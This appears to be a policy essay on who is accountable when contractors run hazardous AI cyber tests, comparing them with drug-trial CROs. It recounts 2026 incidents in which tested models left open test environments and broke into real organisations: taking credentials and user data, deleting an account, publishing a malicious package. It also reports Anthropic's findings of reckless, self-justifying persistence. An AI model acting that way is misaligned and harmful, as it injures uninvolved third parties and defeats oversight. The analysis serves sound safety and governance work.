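# Accountability for dangerous AI capability tests run by outside contractors, with drug trials as the model

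## How hazardous AI tests and drug trials are contracted out

Companies that develop the most capable AI models, known as labs, test their new models before release to learn whether they could do serious harm. Such a test, called a dangerous capability evaluation, may measure whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it can break into a computer network on its own. Labs run many of these tests themselves and pay outside firms to build or run others. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that models from four labs, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had broken into real companies' systems during tests by a single outside firm, Irregular.

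Drug companies have hired similar contractors for decades. Before selling a new medicine, a company must test it on people, and it commonly pays a contract research organization (CRO) to do much of that work. Regulators have had a long time to settle who is accountable for a CRO's mistakes and how to detect them. AI testing has no such established practice, so drug trials are an obvious model. How well that model fits depends on what each industry hands over and to whom.

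### What a test involves

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, began by probing models through chat in 2023 and has since moved to tests in which the model takes actions, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The move from chatbots to agents changed what can go wrong in a test. A chatbot only produces text, so if it writes something dangerous, the harm goes no further than the tester who reads it, provided the tester keeps it private. An agent is a model that software connects to tools such as a command line or a web browser. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats, sometimes for hundreds of turns. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a task in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to tamper with a text message on an up-to-date mobile device. The model took apart the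 relevant system software and found a previously unknown flaw that let an app alter messages it had permission only to read. It tried the attack on its own databases, then used it on the target message. A test like this needs containment, which means controls that keep the agent's actions inside the test environment (the machines, networks and fictional targets that the tester has set up).

Most of the relevant tests take one of two forms. One is the capture-the-flag exercise, a puzzle that security professionals also use for training. The builder sets up a machine with a weakness, hides a secret string (the "flag") on it, and gives the agent a fictional scenario and the goal of retrieving the string. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the challenge as open-ended, with no prescribed method. A script can check whether the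 agent returned the right string, so testers can repeat the exercise many times and report a success rate.

These challenges are easy to grade, but people play the public versions competitively and post their solutions, as an AISI speaker pointed out in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, so a model may have seen the answers before the test. AISI commissioned custom challenges even before it adapted public ones, because it thought it knew better than the organisers of public contests which risks it wanted to model. Contractors earn their income from this demand for private, custom challenges.

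A cyber range is larger than a capture-the-flag exercise, which tests particular skills in isolation. AISI describes its ranges as simulated networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities, which experts arrange into a chain of attack steps. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Testers count the steps an agent completes to measure how far an attack would get. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt.

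That result is already out of date. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders planted no route through it. Irregular's hardest suite, which uses real software and hardware, has no planted weaknesses either. The lack of a planned route probably makes oversight harder as well as the test, because reviewers can't spot a straying agent by its departure from that route and have to judge each unexpected move on its merits.

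Testers usually run these exercises with lowered safeguards. Released models come with monitoring for misuse and with classifiers, which are programs that scan a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous requests. OpenAI (2026) explains that some cyber tests leave such protections off "to measure underlying capability". If a classifier blocks an attack, the tester learns that the classifier works but not whether the model could have carried out the attack. This matters because some attackers find ways around classifiers. Anthropic removed the classifiers and monitoring in the tests it described but kept each model's safety training. In other tests it uses "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training and answer harmful requests too.

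Safety then depends entirely on containment. Anthropic accepts that running without the usual safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". So the riskiest configuration of a model, often one that the public has never used, runs in an environment that someone other than the developer may have built.

### Three kinds of outside tester

Labs and journalists tend to call all outside testers "third parties". The phrase covers three arrangements that differ in what the outsider supplies and who controls the result.

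A testing contractor supplies infrastructure and labour. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the firm's engineers invent companies, build simulated networks for them, and run at least thousands of simulations on a new model before its release, usually testing an older model as well for comparison. The typical turnaround is 48 to 72 hours. The customer is the lab, though governments buy this service too. In a brochure from the security firm SpecterOps (2026), AISI thanks the company for designing and building the ranges used in some of its research.

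An independent evaluator supplies findings that it reaches by its own methods and publishes under its own name. The best-known example is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. METR accepts no funding from AI companies but uses large amounts of free model access from them. Its donors include AISI.

A government institute also reaches its own findings, but it uses public money and, where needed, classified information. AISI is one, and its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The two sometimes work together, as in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Neither is a regulator in the way a drug regulator is. AISI runs hazardous tests itself, so it can have accidents too.

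In practice, a contractor may both build tests for labs and publish assessments of their models, as Irregular does. Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in the hardest suite, compared with 34 for its predecessor, and concluded that offensive use could pose meaningful risk to real systems. These findings are unflattering to OpenAI, but OpenAI is a customer of Irregular, which thanks it in the same report for its commitment to testing.

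OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists an Irregular assessment of GPT-5 next to one by METR, as two examples of the same kind of testing. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and it never ties payment to results. It also reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and accuracy, and its sample contract terms call the assessor "Supplier". These practices may be reasonable, but they mean that a reader learns very little from the words "third-party tested" about whether the tester could have published unfavorable results over the lab's objection.

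Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that an outside firm that depends on repeat business from labs has a reason to please them, even if nobody asks it to. For the highest-stakes risks, they prefer a bigger role for publicly accountable bodies, which are more independent but cost more. They also note that much of the expertise is in private companies, so a government that takes over the work may well end up hiring contractors, as AISI did.

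### Why labs go outside

Labs have more money and computing power than any of the firms they hire. The industry's fullest explanation of why labs still hire outside firms is *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, a membership body of AI companies. The report describes what members do or have considered, but does not set a standard.

Some outside work is confirmation, in which the outsider checks the lab's own testing, for example by repeating an experiment whose result was surprising or fell just short of a danger threshold. Other work tests robustness, with the outsider using its own methods to see whether the lab's conclusion holds. The third function, which the Forum calls supplementation, is closest to ordinary contracting. The lab hires outside specialists it lacks, or extra staff for the busy weeks before a release, so it does not need to keep a large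 permanent team for every kind of risk.

Only the first two add credibility. A lab that rents an attack simulation gains capacity, but it still decides what to run and what the result means. Anthropic says it uses partners both because they offer scenarios "more diverse than we could build alone" and because they provide independent assessments. When one firm does both jobs for the same lab, people can extend the trust merited by the assessment to the infrastructure, which nobody outside has checked.

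Qualified firms are also scarce. The Forum writes that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that it is hard to find people who combine skill at drawing out a model's full abilities with deep knowledge of a field such as cybersecurity. Competing labs therefore tend to use the same suppliers, so a mistake in one supplier's environment can affect several labs at once.

### A drug trial from protocol to submission

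Suppose a small biotechnology company has a promising drug for high cholesterol and wants to sell it in the United States. The company is the sponsor, which means it starts the trial and takes responsibility for it. It writes a protocol, the document that sets out who may enrol, what dose they get and what the doctors will measure. It files its plans with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the regulator that decides whether an unapproved drug may be given to people and, years later, whether it may be sold. An ethics committee also reviews the protocol.

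The sponsor then signs a contract with a CRO, and US rules let it transfer named duties to that firm in writing. The CRO finds hospitals and clinics to serve as trial sites. A clinical investigator, normally a physician, runs the trial at each site. The investigator's team explains the risks to each prospective participant, obtains signed consent, gives the drug or the comparison treatment, and records what happens. Monitors from the CRO check those records while the trial runs. When the last participant has finished, data managers resolve the remaining errors and lock the database so that nobody can change it unnoticed. Statisticians then compare the groups. The sponsor submits the results to the FDA, along with its laboratory and manufacturing data, and asks for approval.

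Sponsors divide the work of a drug trial with contractors in different ways. *Unlocking the potential of Contract Research Organizations in Africa's clinical trials ecosystem* lists the services that contract research organisations (CROs) typically offer, from planning and recruitment to statistics and regulatory affairs. In *Strengthening clinical development activities and preparedness for vaccine manufacturers from emerging countries*, a survey of 26 vaccine makers, half always outsourced data management and statistics, and another 42% sometimes did. Only 4 of 25 always kept monitoring in house, but about three quarters wrote the final study report themselves. The sample is small and specialised, but it makes sense that companies would outsource the work of a trial more readily than the report on it.

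Sponsors first used CROs for narrow tasks such as biostatistics, and the CROs' role grew as the number of trials did, according to the editorial *Pirates of Clinical Trials*. The best recent estimate is that outside services took 53% of drug development spending in 2025, up from 19% in 2000. It comes from Ken Getz of Tufts University, whose data appear in *The State of Clinical Trials* (2025), a slide deck from CTTI, a partnership that the FDA co-founded. The rest of the spending went to companies' own staff and to trial sites. Outside services include technology vendors, so the share for CROs alone is somewhat lower. In an Italian sample of 513 mostly industry-sponsored trials, CROs were involved in 462 (90%), according to *Validation of the Ontario Protocol Assessment Level (OPAL) Tool*.

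Drug sponsors' reasons for outsourcing only partly overlap with those of AI labs. *The Early and Intensive Motor Training for Spinal Cord Injury Trial*, which draws lessons from one large international study, recommends a CRO where a research team lacks the experience or capacity to manage every component. It also warns that assumptions about what the contract includes can leave gaps. In drug trials, nobody expects the CRO to make the results more believable. That is the role of the FDA, which examines the submission whoever ran the trial. One study of Korean trials, *Exploring the divergence in perspectives on clinical trial operations in South Korea*, counted CROs on the sponsor's side.

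Many drug sponsors could not run trials without contractors. IQVIA (2026), itself a large CRO, reports that emerging companies started 68% of all trials in 2025, up from 56% in 2019. Such a sponsor may be much smaller than the firm it hires and know less about running a trial. In AI testing, by contrast, the lab is much larger than its contractor, knows its own model best, and can afford to check the contractor's work.

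### Where the comparison fits, and its main limit

The AI lab corresponds to the drug trial's sponsor, and the testing contractor to the contract research organization (CRO). In both industries, a company develops a product whose dangers it does not yet fully know and pays another firm to help identify them before the product reaches the public.

Drug trials move much more slowly than AI tests. According to the CTTI deck, the average late-stage pivotal trial now involves 106 sites in 13 countries and 737 patients. Outside cancer and rare diseases, mid- and late-stage trials take about 1,081 days from final protocol to locked database, including 146 days before anyone enrols. A sponsor therefore has months to inspect a site and train its staff. When a contractor delivers AI tests in two or three days, there is no time for this, so any check that labs borrow from drug trials has to happen before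 the order comes in or run automatically.

The main limit of the drug-trial model is that an escaped AI test can harm people who never agreed to take part and may never learn what happened. With narrow exceptions for emergencies, participants in a drug trial have consented after someone explained the dangers. The site has their names, and an investigator sees them regularly and will notice if they fall ill. When Anthropic contacted organisations that its models had broken into, the two it managed to reach had not detected anything. Individuals are exposed as well as companies. AISI acknowledges in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that agents in one of its own tests took sustained action "against real people". Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) quotes a similar warning from Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro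 of the security company SentinelOne, who thinks the models may have harmed people nobody has identified yet.

Consent forms and the physician who watches over each participant therefore have no useful counterpart in AI testing. If an agent leaves its test environment, the evidence is most likely to be in the lab's and the contractor's logs, so someone has to be responsible for reading them. Other drug trial rules, such as those requiring sound records and honest data, carry over better because they also protect the patients who will take the drug after approval. Like the people an AI test could harm, those patients take no part in the testing.

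## The 2026 incidents at a testing contractor shared by four AI labs

Irregular, a young company founded in Israel by Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, had 50 employees in September 2026, according to Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026). Between January and July of that year, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google left test environments that Irregular had built and broke into the systems of real organisations. The models didn't have to defeat any containment, because the test machines could reach the internet. According to Anthropic, neither it nor Irregular knew this.

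The Hugging Face incident, which became public the same summer, happened in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated environment, then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models and data. The Irregular tests, by contrast, lacked isolation from the start.

### Two faults in the test environment

Irregular built one of its scenarios to find out whether a model could help a rogue employee at a medium-sized company reach sensitive data in a production database. The model had to survey the company's systems, find private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. The instructions gave the model the company's name and the internal addresses of the simulated machines.

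Irregular's engineers had made up the name. They normally check that an invented name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but this time they missed a little-known domain. This made no difference in the vast majority of runs, because the models kept to the simulated machines. In a handful, usually after hundreds of turns, a model looked for the company elsewhere, found the real site and attacked it.

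It could reach the site only because of the other fault, the open internet connection. Anthropic and OpenAI both say their models were told they had no internet access. A model told this has a reason to treat any website it can reach as part of the exercise, so the false statement was probably worse than saying nothing. Anthropic concedes that its Claude models might have behaved differently if they had been told in the prompt that they had internet access.

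The open connection did more damage than the fictional company's matching name, which would have been harmless on an isolated network. An open connection is dangerous whatever the company is called, and in three of Anthropic's four incidents no name matched.

In most of those incidents, the model had also run out of ways to finish the exercise inside the test environment, which neither fault explains. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target without finding the flag. An unreleased research model lost its target midway because the machine was set to run for only 24 hours. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 disabled its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. An agent with an impossible task and a live connection tends to look outside the test environment, so whoever runs a test needs to know when the scenario has broken.

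Several other safeguards could have caught the problem. Anthropic's July report lists those the company thinks were missing on both sides: a check of every route to the internet before the tests began, live monitoring of the logs, and a more thorough reading of transcripts or network records afterwards. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag it was told to find.

Anthropic's later experiments suggest it was optimistic in July, when it thought a clear statement of scope would likely have kept Claude off the internet. Researchers replayed parts of one incident, involving Claude Mythos 5, and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder was three turns old. A rule at the top of a prompt would have been hundreds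 of turns old by the time it mattered. It might still have kept the model from going out of scope in the first place, which the experiment didn't test, but I wouldn't want it to be the main defence.

The fault took far longer to notice than to fix. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports second-hand that Lahav told Bloomberg on 3 November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, that Irregular corrected this the same day, and that time pressures had played a part. But the early Opus 4.6 had got out in January through the same route that the research model later used, and the date in the research model's own reasoning was June 2026. At least one way out therefore seems to have stayed open for about five months, through many rounds of testing.

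### What the models did to real systems

Anthropic has published by far the most detail. Its September assessment covers four incidents over seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The methods were mostly basic, such as trying weak passwords or using pages that required no login.

Opus 4.7 accounts for four of the seven runs. Each time, it mistook the real company for its fictional target of the same name. In these runs, the model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In July, Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had found. In the most aggressive run, the model downloaded users' email addresses, pulled chat histories and deleted a user's account, stopping only when the site's backend stopped responding. It also found accounts with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had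 left. That fits Irregular's statement that models from several customers attacked the same domain.

Mythos 5 caused the incident that reached the most systems. A document in its exercise told a fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language. The model wrote and published a malicious package under that name. It spent most of the session getting an account on the registry, and tried to find money to pay for a phone number in the process. The package was online for less than an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors that deliberately install new packages to check them for malware, so ordinary users seem not to have been affected. But one vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that vendor's live database.

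The research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets after its own target went down. It misidentified nearby machines as other competitors' targets in the same exercise, broke into one company's application, downloaded files and planted a script for remote control. When it identified the name of a real company, it labelled the system out of scope and stopped.

In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 used a password it had found to gain administrator access to a third party's machine. It changed the machine's settings and read one person's private information. The session ended when the model used up its text allowance.

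The other three labs have released much less. OpenAI says one of its models exploited a basic weakness in a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular found no impact beyond that site's own data, but had not finished its audit when OpenAI wrote this. Meta's case involved a then-unreleased version of its Muse Spark 1.1 model. In early July the model exploited a vulnerability, accessed information and changed a website's database, according to EconoTimes. Meta's security team reviewed more than 10,000 records of the model's activity.

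Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model guessed passwords until it got into one company's systems and found credentials for the other two in a public repository. In each case, it stopped once it identified the company as real. It reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

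This list may be incomplete. In August, when only three labs had come forward, Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's case became public in September.

### Where the accounts differ

Irregular's and Anthropic's accounts contradict each other if taken literally. Irregular says the whole affair was one issue, which "originated from a single evaluation scenario". Anthropic says each of the three incidents it reported in July "involved a different fictional capture-the-flag scenario", and the fourth came from another exercise in the same environment.

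The accounts can be partly reconciled, depending on what the "issue" was. Irregular's account deals mainly with the matching name, and a single scenario does seem to explain the Opus 4.7 runs and at least some of what happened at the other labs. It can't explain the malicious package, or the two models that lost their targets. All of Anthropic's incidents share the missing isolation. If that is the "one issue", Irregular is right that there was one, but it did not come from a single scenario.

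A contractor can deal with a bad scenario by withdrawing it, but if the fault lies in the infrastructure underneath, every test that ran on it during those months needs to be reviewed.

Irregular's August description of the targets was evidently too narrow. It described attacks on one domain and, in one instance, on another site with a similar name, but Google later confirmed break-ins at three companies. An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that the Gemini incident involved the same security issues as the others, which may well be true of the open connection.

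The companies also disagree about why the connection was open. OpenAI calls it a misconfiguration of a test that was meant to be offline. Anthropic uses that word too, but in July it also blamed "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". That suggests the lab and the contractor had different ideas of what they were building, in which case the mistake may not have been the builder's alone.

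Some evidence supports the misunderstanding explanation. A source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, and that the evaluations typically had internet access. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes essential because real attackers use the internet. It also concluded that it should document each test's setup and assumptions more clearly with its customers. My best guess is that the environments were online unless someone turned on isolation, and that each side assumed the other had done so. This would fit Lahav's remark about controls that nobody configured, but none of the companies has confirmed it.

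Irregular's most contentious claim is that the matching-name incident reveals nothing particularly notable about any specific model, since the site lacked common security practices and most frontier models could easily have exploited it. Its spokesperson told Martin that the incidents involved no "sophisticated cyber action". Martin points out that this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the "extensive lengths" to which Mythos 5 went. I think both descriptions are accurate, because the models used simple techniques with extraordinary persistence. But how skilled the models were doesn't settle whether they behaved acceptably.

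Constantin also sees the incidents as a supplier management problem rather than as four labs losing control of four models. Anthropic took a similar position in July.

### Anthropic's change of view

In its July report, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and runs the test. Anthropic argued that Claude had acted reasonably on the false information it was given. It took the models to believe they were in a simulation because that claim appeared in their reasoning.

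By September it had withdrawn that argument, on the grounds that a model's statements about its beliefs were too weak as evidence for such a strong claim. The new assessment describes two forms of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intends. "Biased reasoning" is reading evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on. "Recklessness" is a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

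The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each output the model had received during the incident, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to come from real systems, but the model had clearly labelled about 1% of them that way during the incident. So it could recognise signs of the real internet, but rarely did so once it was committed to a plan.

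Another experiment tested whether the model would have acted differently if it had recognised those signs. Researchers cut the transcript just before the model committed to publishing its package, edited the preceding output to make the internet look more real, and let the model continue. The model said that the target might be real in 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45%, the same share as before. Only a blunt statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route, and it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of those continuations.

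These results are strong evidence against the July explanation. If Mythos 5 had attacked real systems only because it thought they were fake, evidence that they were real should have held it back.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It wrote plainly that it had reached a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Adding a record showing that the business was years old barely changed how often the model accessed the site. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the rate from about 69% to 23%, and in nearly all of the remaining cases the model read the site without changing anything. A direct note from the operator cut the rate to zero. A clear rule about authorisation, which neither Anthropic nor Irregular had given this model, might well have prevented the harm in its case.

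In July, the research model had looked like the good example because it stopped by itself. But when Anthropic replayed that moment many times, allowing up to ten further actions each time, the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. It might have stopped in more of them with more actions, but its conduct in the original run was at least partly luck. The model did better in another replay, where the instructions offered a command for ending a broken test without penalty. It used the command every time, within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

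The early Opus 4.6 did have a command for giving up, but the command did not work when the model tried to use it. The model tried to give up seven more times before the session ended. Irregular had left the connection open, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its own harness.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the problem, a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, and tested a range of models on it. In 82% of runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

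Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which are older than Mythos 5, scored 21% and 22%, better than either of the newer models. Mythos 5 was an outlier, so the results don't show steady improvement. The absolute rates are also hard to interpret, because an automated tester was actively trying to draw out bad behaviour and because the models that concluded they were in a simulation were correct this time.

A choice Anthropic made during training may partly explain the model's behaviour. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on impossible tasks where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. The version without those exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the exercises a mistake that likely contributed to the behaviour, though it has not found a single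 root cause.

Anthropic is assessing its own product, and it relied heavily on other AI models to grade the results. But the September findings shift blame from a supplier to Anthropic and contradict its earlier defence, so I would trust their general direction more than any particular percentage. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

### What a contractor can be blamed for

I don't think a contractor can excuse the open connection by arguing that it supplied a test and the lab supplied a model that behaved badly. Irregular has not quite made this argument, but it is an obvious one after Anthropic's September assessment. Containment that holds only when the model behaves well is of little use in a test with lowered safeguards. Anthropic criticizes its own models but still believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

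Similarly, if a contract research organization running a drug trial gives a participant ten times the planned dose, the error is the organization's, however toxic the drug turns out to be.

The rarity of the incidents doesn't excuse much either. Irregular says that they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's July figures, six harmful runs among 141,006, come to about 1 in 23,500. But even at the lower rate, a contractor that ran 5,000 simulations before each of ten model releases would expect about two such runs. Rarity also makes the runs harder to find afterwards, because the logs are full of attacks that are supposed to be there. That difficulty is a reason to put more effort into containing the model.

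The lab has to answer for what only it could know or control. Irregular did not choose which version of Mythos 5 to release, and it had no obvious way to learn that this model was unusually prone to explaining away evidence. Anthropic had already reported milder forms of the behaviour in its earlier models. Anthropic also wrote the prompt that denied any internet access, ran the harness with the broken exit command, and could itself have tested the connection before trusting it. Each of these made an incident more likely or more harmful once the connection was open.

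The models' conduct affected how much harm followed. Gemini reportedly stopped when it recognised real companies, while Opus 4.7 carried on in all four of its runs. But a model can't compensate a victim or lose a contract, so the lab that trained it should answer for its misbehaviour.

I would hold Irregular mainly responsible for the models getting out, with a substantial share for the labs that never checked. I would also hold each lab responsible for what its model did next. Anthropic goes further and says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is sensible for repairing a system, but it would be a poor basis for deciding who owes what to the companies that were attacked.

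Irregular does not seem to have lost much business over the affair so far. Nevo, its technology chief, told Globes that the company had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had grown stronger. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and he gave the interview before Google's case came out. But if he is right, labs are not punishing this kind of failure by taking their work elsewhere, perhaps because so few other firms can do it.

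Blame will be harder to assign when a contractor has isolated its environment properly and a model gets out anyway. Irregular expects that better use of existing safeguards would prevent most incidents like these, but warns that this may change as models improve. OpenAI's models have already broken out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw. If that happened at a contractor, the escape alone would not show negligence. That would depend on whether the contractor had taken the precautions it agreed to take, but in the Irregular tests, if Sabin's source is right, the two sides had not settled how the internet connection was supposed to work.

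## Deciding which duties pass to the contractor and which stay with the lab

The Irregular tests went wrong partly because the labs and the contractor had not settled who would make sure the network was closed. US drug regulations address such gaps by leaving the sponsor responsible for any duty it has not handed over in writing.

### What US law lets a sponsor hand over

The sponsor starts with all the duties. Section 312.50 of the federal drug regulations, in eCFR's *Part 312—Investigational New Drug Application*, makes the sponsor responsible for choosing qualified investigators, giving them the information they need, and ensuring that the trial follows its protocol and is properly monitored. The sponsor must also keep its application to the FDA in effect and make sure that the FDA and the investigators learn promptly of significant new risks. Later sections add more specific duties, such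 as stopping the affected trials within five working days of deciding that the drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk.

Section 312.52 allows the sponsor to transfer "responsibility for any or all of the obligations" to a CRO, as long as it describes the transfer in writing. A sponsor that transfers only some duties must describe each one, but a general statement is enough if it transfers all of them. The sponsor keeps any duty the written description doesn't cover.

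Under this default, the sponsor bears the consequences of vague drafting, so it has a reason to be precise, though some sponsors are not. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Sponsors and CROs both have key role in quality; FDA* (2011), Ann Meeker O'Connell, then an acting associate director at the FDA, named "a lack of clarity in the transfer of obligations" as a source of trouble.

A CRO that takes on a duty and fails to perform it faces "the same regulatory action as a sponsor". The FDA also knows which duties the CRO has taken on, because the 1987 rule text in FDA's *New drug antibiotic and biologic drug product regulations* requires the sponsor's application to name the CRO, identify the trial and list the duties transferred.

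### Whether the sponsor always remains responsible

People in the drug industry often say that a sponsor remains responsible whatever it outsources. A typical statement, from a guest column in Clinical Leader (2022), is that it is "still the sponsor's responsibility to ensure the quality of that work."

This goes beyond the text of section 312.52. The section lets a sponsor transfer responsibility as well as work, and no clause in it keeps the sponsor answerable for a duty it has properly handed over. The duty to ensure proper monitoring is one of the obligations in Part 312, so a sponsor could apparently transfer even that.

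The saying better describes how the FDA behaves. McKnight (2021), in *Device Clinical Investigations*, interprets the drug rules as leaving broad oversight duties with the sponsor and making the CRO responsible as well. The Clinical Leader column cites 2013 FDA guidance under which a sponsor may delegate monitoring but must still oversee the CRO that does it. The FDA's inspection manual, *Sponsors and Contract Research Organizations* (2021), instructs inspectors to examine how the sponsor oversaw outsourced work. Eglovitch (2022), in *Sponsors need to maintain robust oversight of CROs*, reports that, according to lawyers, weak oversight of contractors is a common violation in the FDA's warning letters to sponsors.

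The manual also calls the sponsor "ultimately responsible for the integrity of the study submitted to FDA", but even this is ambiguous because its definition of "sponsor" normally includes a CRO that has taken on sponsor duties. A sponsor that has transferred a duty in writing therefore has a decent textual argument that only the CRO is responsible for that duty, but would be unwise to rely on it during an inspection.

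The international standard is much clearer. It is the *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2025) from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree on common rules. A sponsor may transfer any or all of its trial-related "activities", a term that covers tasks, duties and functions, but it keeps "ultimate responsibility" for them. Under the US regulation, section 312.52, responsibility for a transferred duty can pass to the contractor. Under both texts, the sponsor keeps any duty it doesn't specifically transfer.

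The sponsor's oversight under E6(R3) also covers important work that the contractor subcontracts. The contractor should manage the quality of its own work and report to the sponsor any incident that might affect participants' safety or the results. Sidley's *International council finalizes modernized global good clinical practice guideline* (2025) notes that the new version replaces "contract research organizations" with "service providers" because sponsors now use more small firms for specific jobs, such as running electronic systems. The wider term suits AI testing, where one firm might write the scenario and another rent out the machines that run it.

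E6(R3) took effect for new trials in the European Union in July 2025, and the FDA published it as final guidance that September, according to a timeline from The CRC Toolkit. FDA guidance is not binding, so section 312.52 remains the law in the United States and E6(R3) is advice on how to follow it.

### A stricter rule for medical devices

US rules for trials of medical devices, such as implants, don't allow sponsors to transfer their duties to a contractor. eCFR's *Part 812—Investigational Device Exemptions* gives the sponsor much the same duties as the drug rules but has no counterpart to section 312.52. It mentions CROs only when it defines a monitor, who may work for one.

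A device company can still hire a contract research organization (CRO), but the regulations give the CRO no duties of its own, so the FDA's manual holds the sponsor responsible for "any regulatory noncompliance by a CRO". As a narrow exception, a later section of the same part of the eCFR lets a sponsor pass custody of records to anyone who accepts responsibility for keeping them.

The device rule is simpler than the drug rule, and it doesn't let sponsors use a contract to avoid responsibility. But it gives the regulator less power over a CRO that does bad work.

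For now, AI labs should follow the ICH version, under which a sponsor can delegate work but keeps ultimate responsibility for it. US drug law can let responsibility pass to a CRO because the FDA has authority over the CRO. A testing contractor has no comparable regulator, so a lab that transferred responsibility for containment would be moving it from a very large company to a small, unsupervised one. US law also lets a sponsor transfer all its duties in one sentence, which makes more sense for a small biotechnology company than for a lab.

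If a government gives an agency power over AI testing, it would be worth adding the other half of section 312.52, which makes the contractor directly answerable for the duties it accepts. The lab could remain answerable for those duties too.

### The default rule applied to the Irregular tests

Nothing in Anthropic's account indicates that anyone was responsible for confirming that the network was sealed. The contract is not public and may assign that check to someone. If it doesn't, section 312.52 would have left the check with Anthropic, as the client. The same would apply to OpenAI, Google and Meta for their own tests.

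Under the default rule, the four labs would each have had a duty to check Irregular's environments, and if any of them had found the open connection, Irregular could have fixed it for all four. Irregular would still be to blame for building the environment badly.

However, copying the rule into AI contracts would not be enough. The rule works for drug trials because Part 312 already lists the sponsor's duties, so any duty the contract omits stays with the sponsor. AI testing has no comparable list. If nothing obliges a lab to isolate a test and the contract doesn't mention isolation, neither the lab nor the contractor has a duty to do it. Labs and contractors therefore have to list the duties before they can divide them.

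### One cyber test, duty by duty

Suppose a lab wants to know whether an unreleased model can break into a company's network. The lab runs the model with lowered safeguards through its own harness, and a contractor builds and hosts the simulated company. The lab remains accountable for every duty in the table below, but each duty has an owner, who does the work, and a checker, who confirms it without taking the owner's word.

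| Duty | Owner | Checker | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating the network | Contractor | Lab | Tries to reach the internet from every machine before the first run |
| Choosing fictional names and addresses | Contractor | Lab | Looks up each one to see whether it belongs to anybody |
| Wording the scope | Lab | Contractor | Compares each statement in the prompt with the environment as built |
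| Watching the run live | Lab | Contractor | Sets its own alarms on network traffic, separate from the lab's view of the model |
| Stopping a run | Lab | Contractor | Rehearses the stop beforehand, and can cut the connection itself |
| Keeping logs | Contractor | Lab | Copies the network logs during the run and matches them with its own transcripts |
| Telling victims | Lab | Contractor | Compares the lab's list of affected organisations with the network logs |

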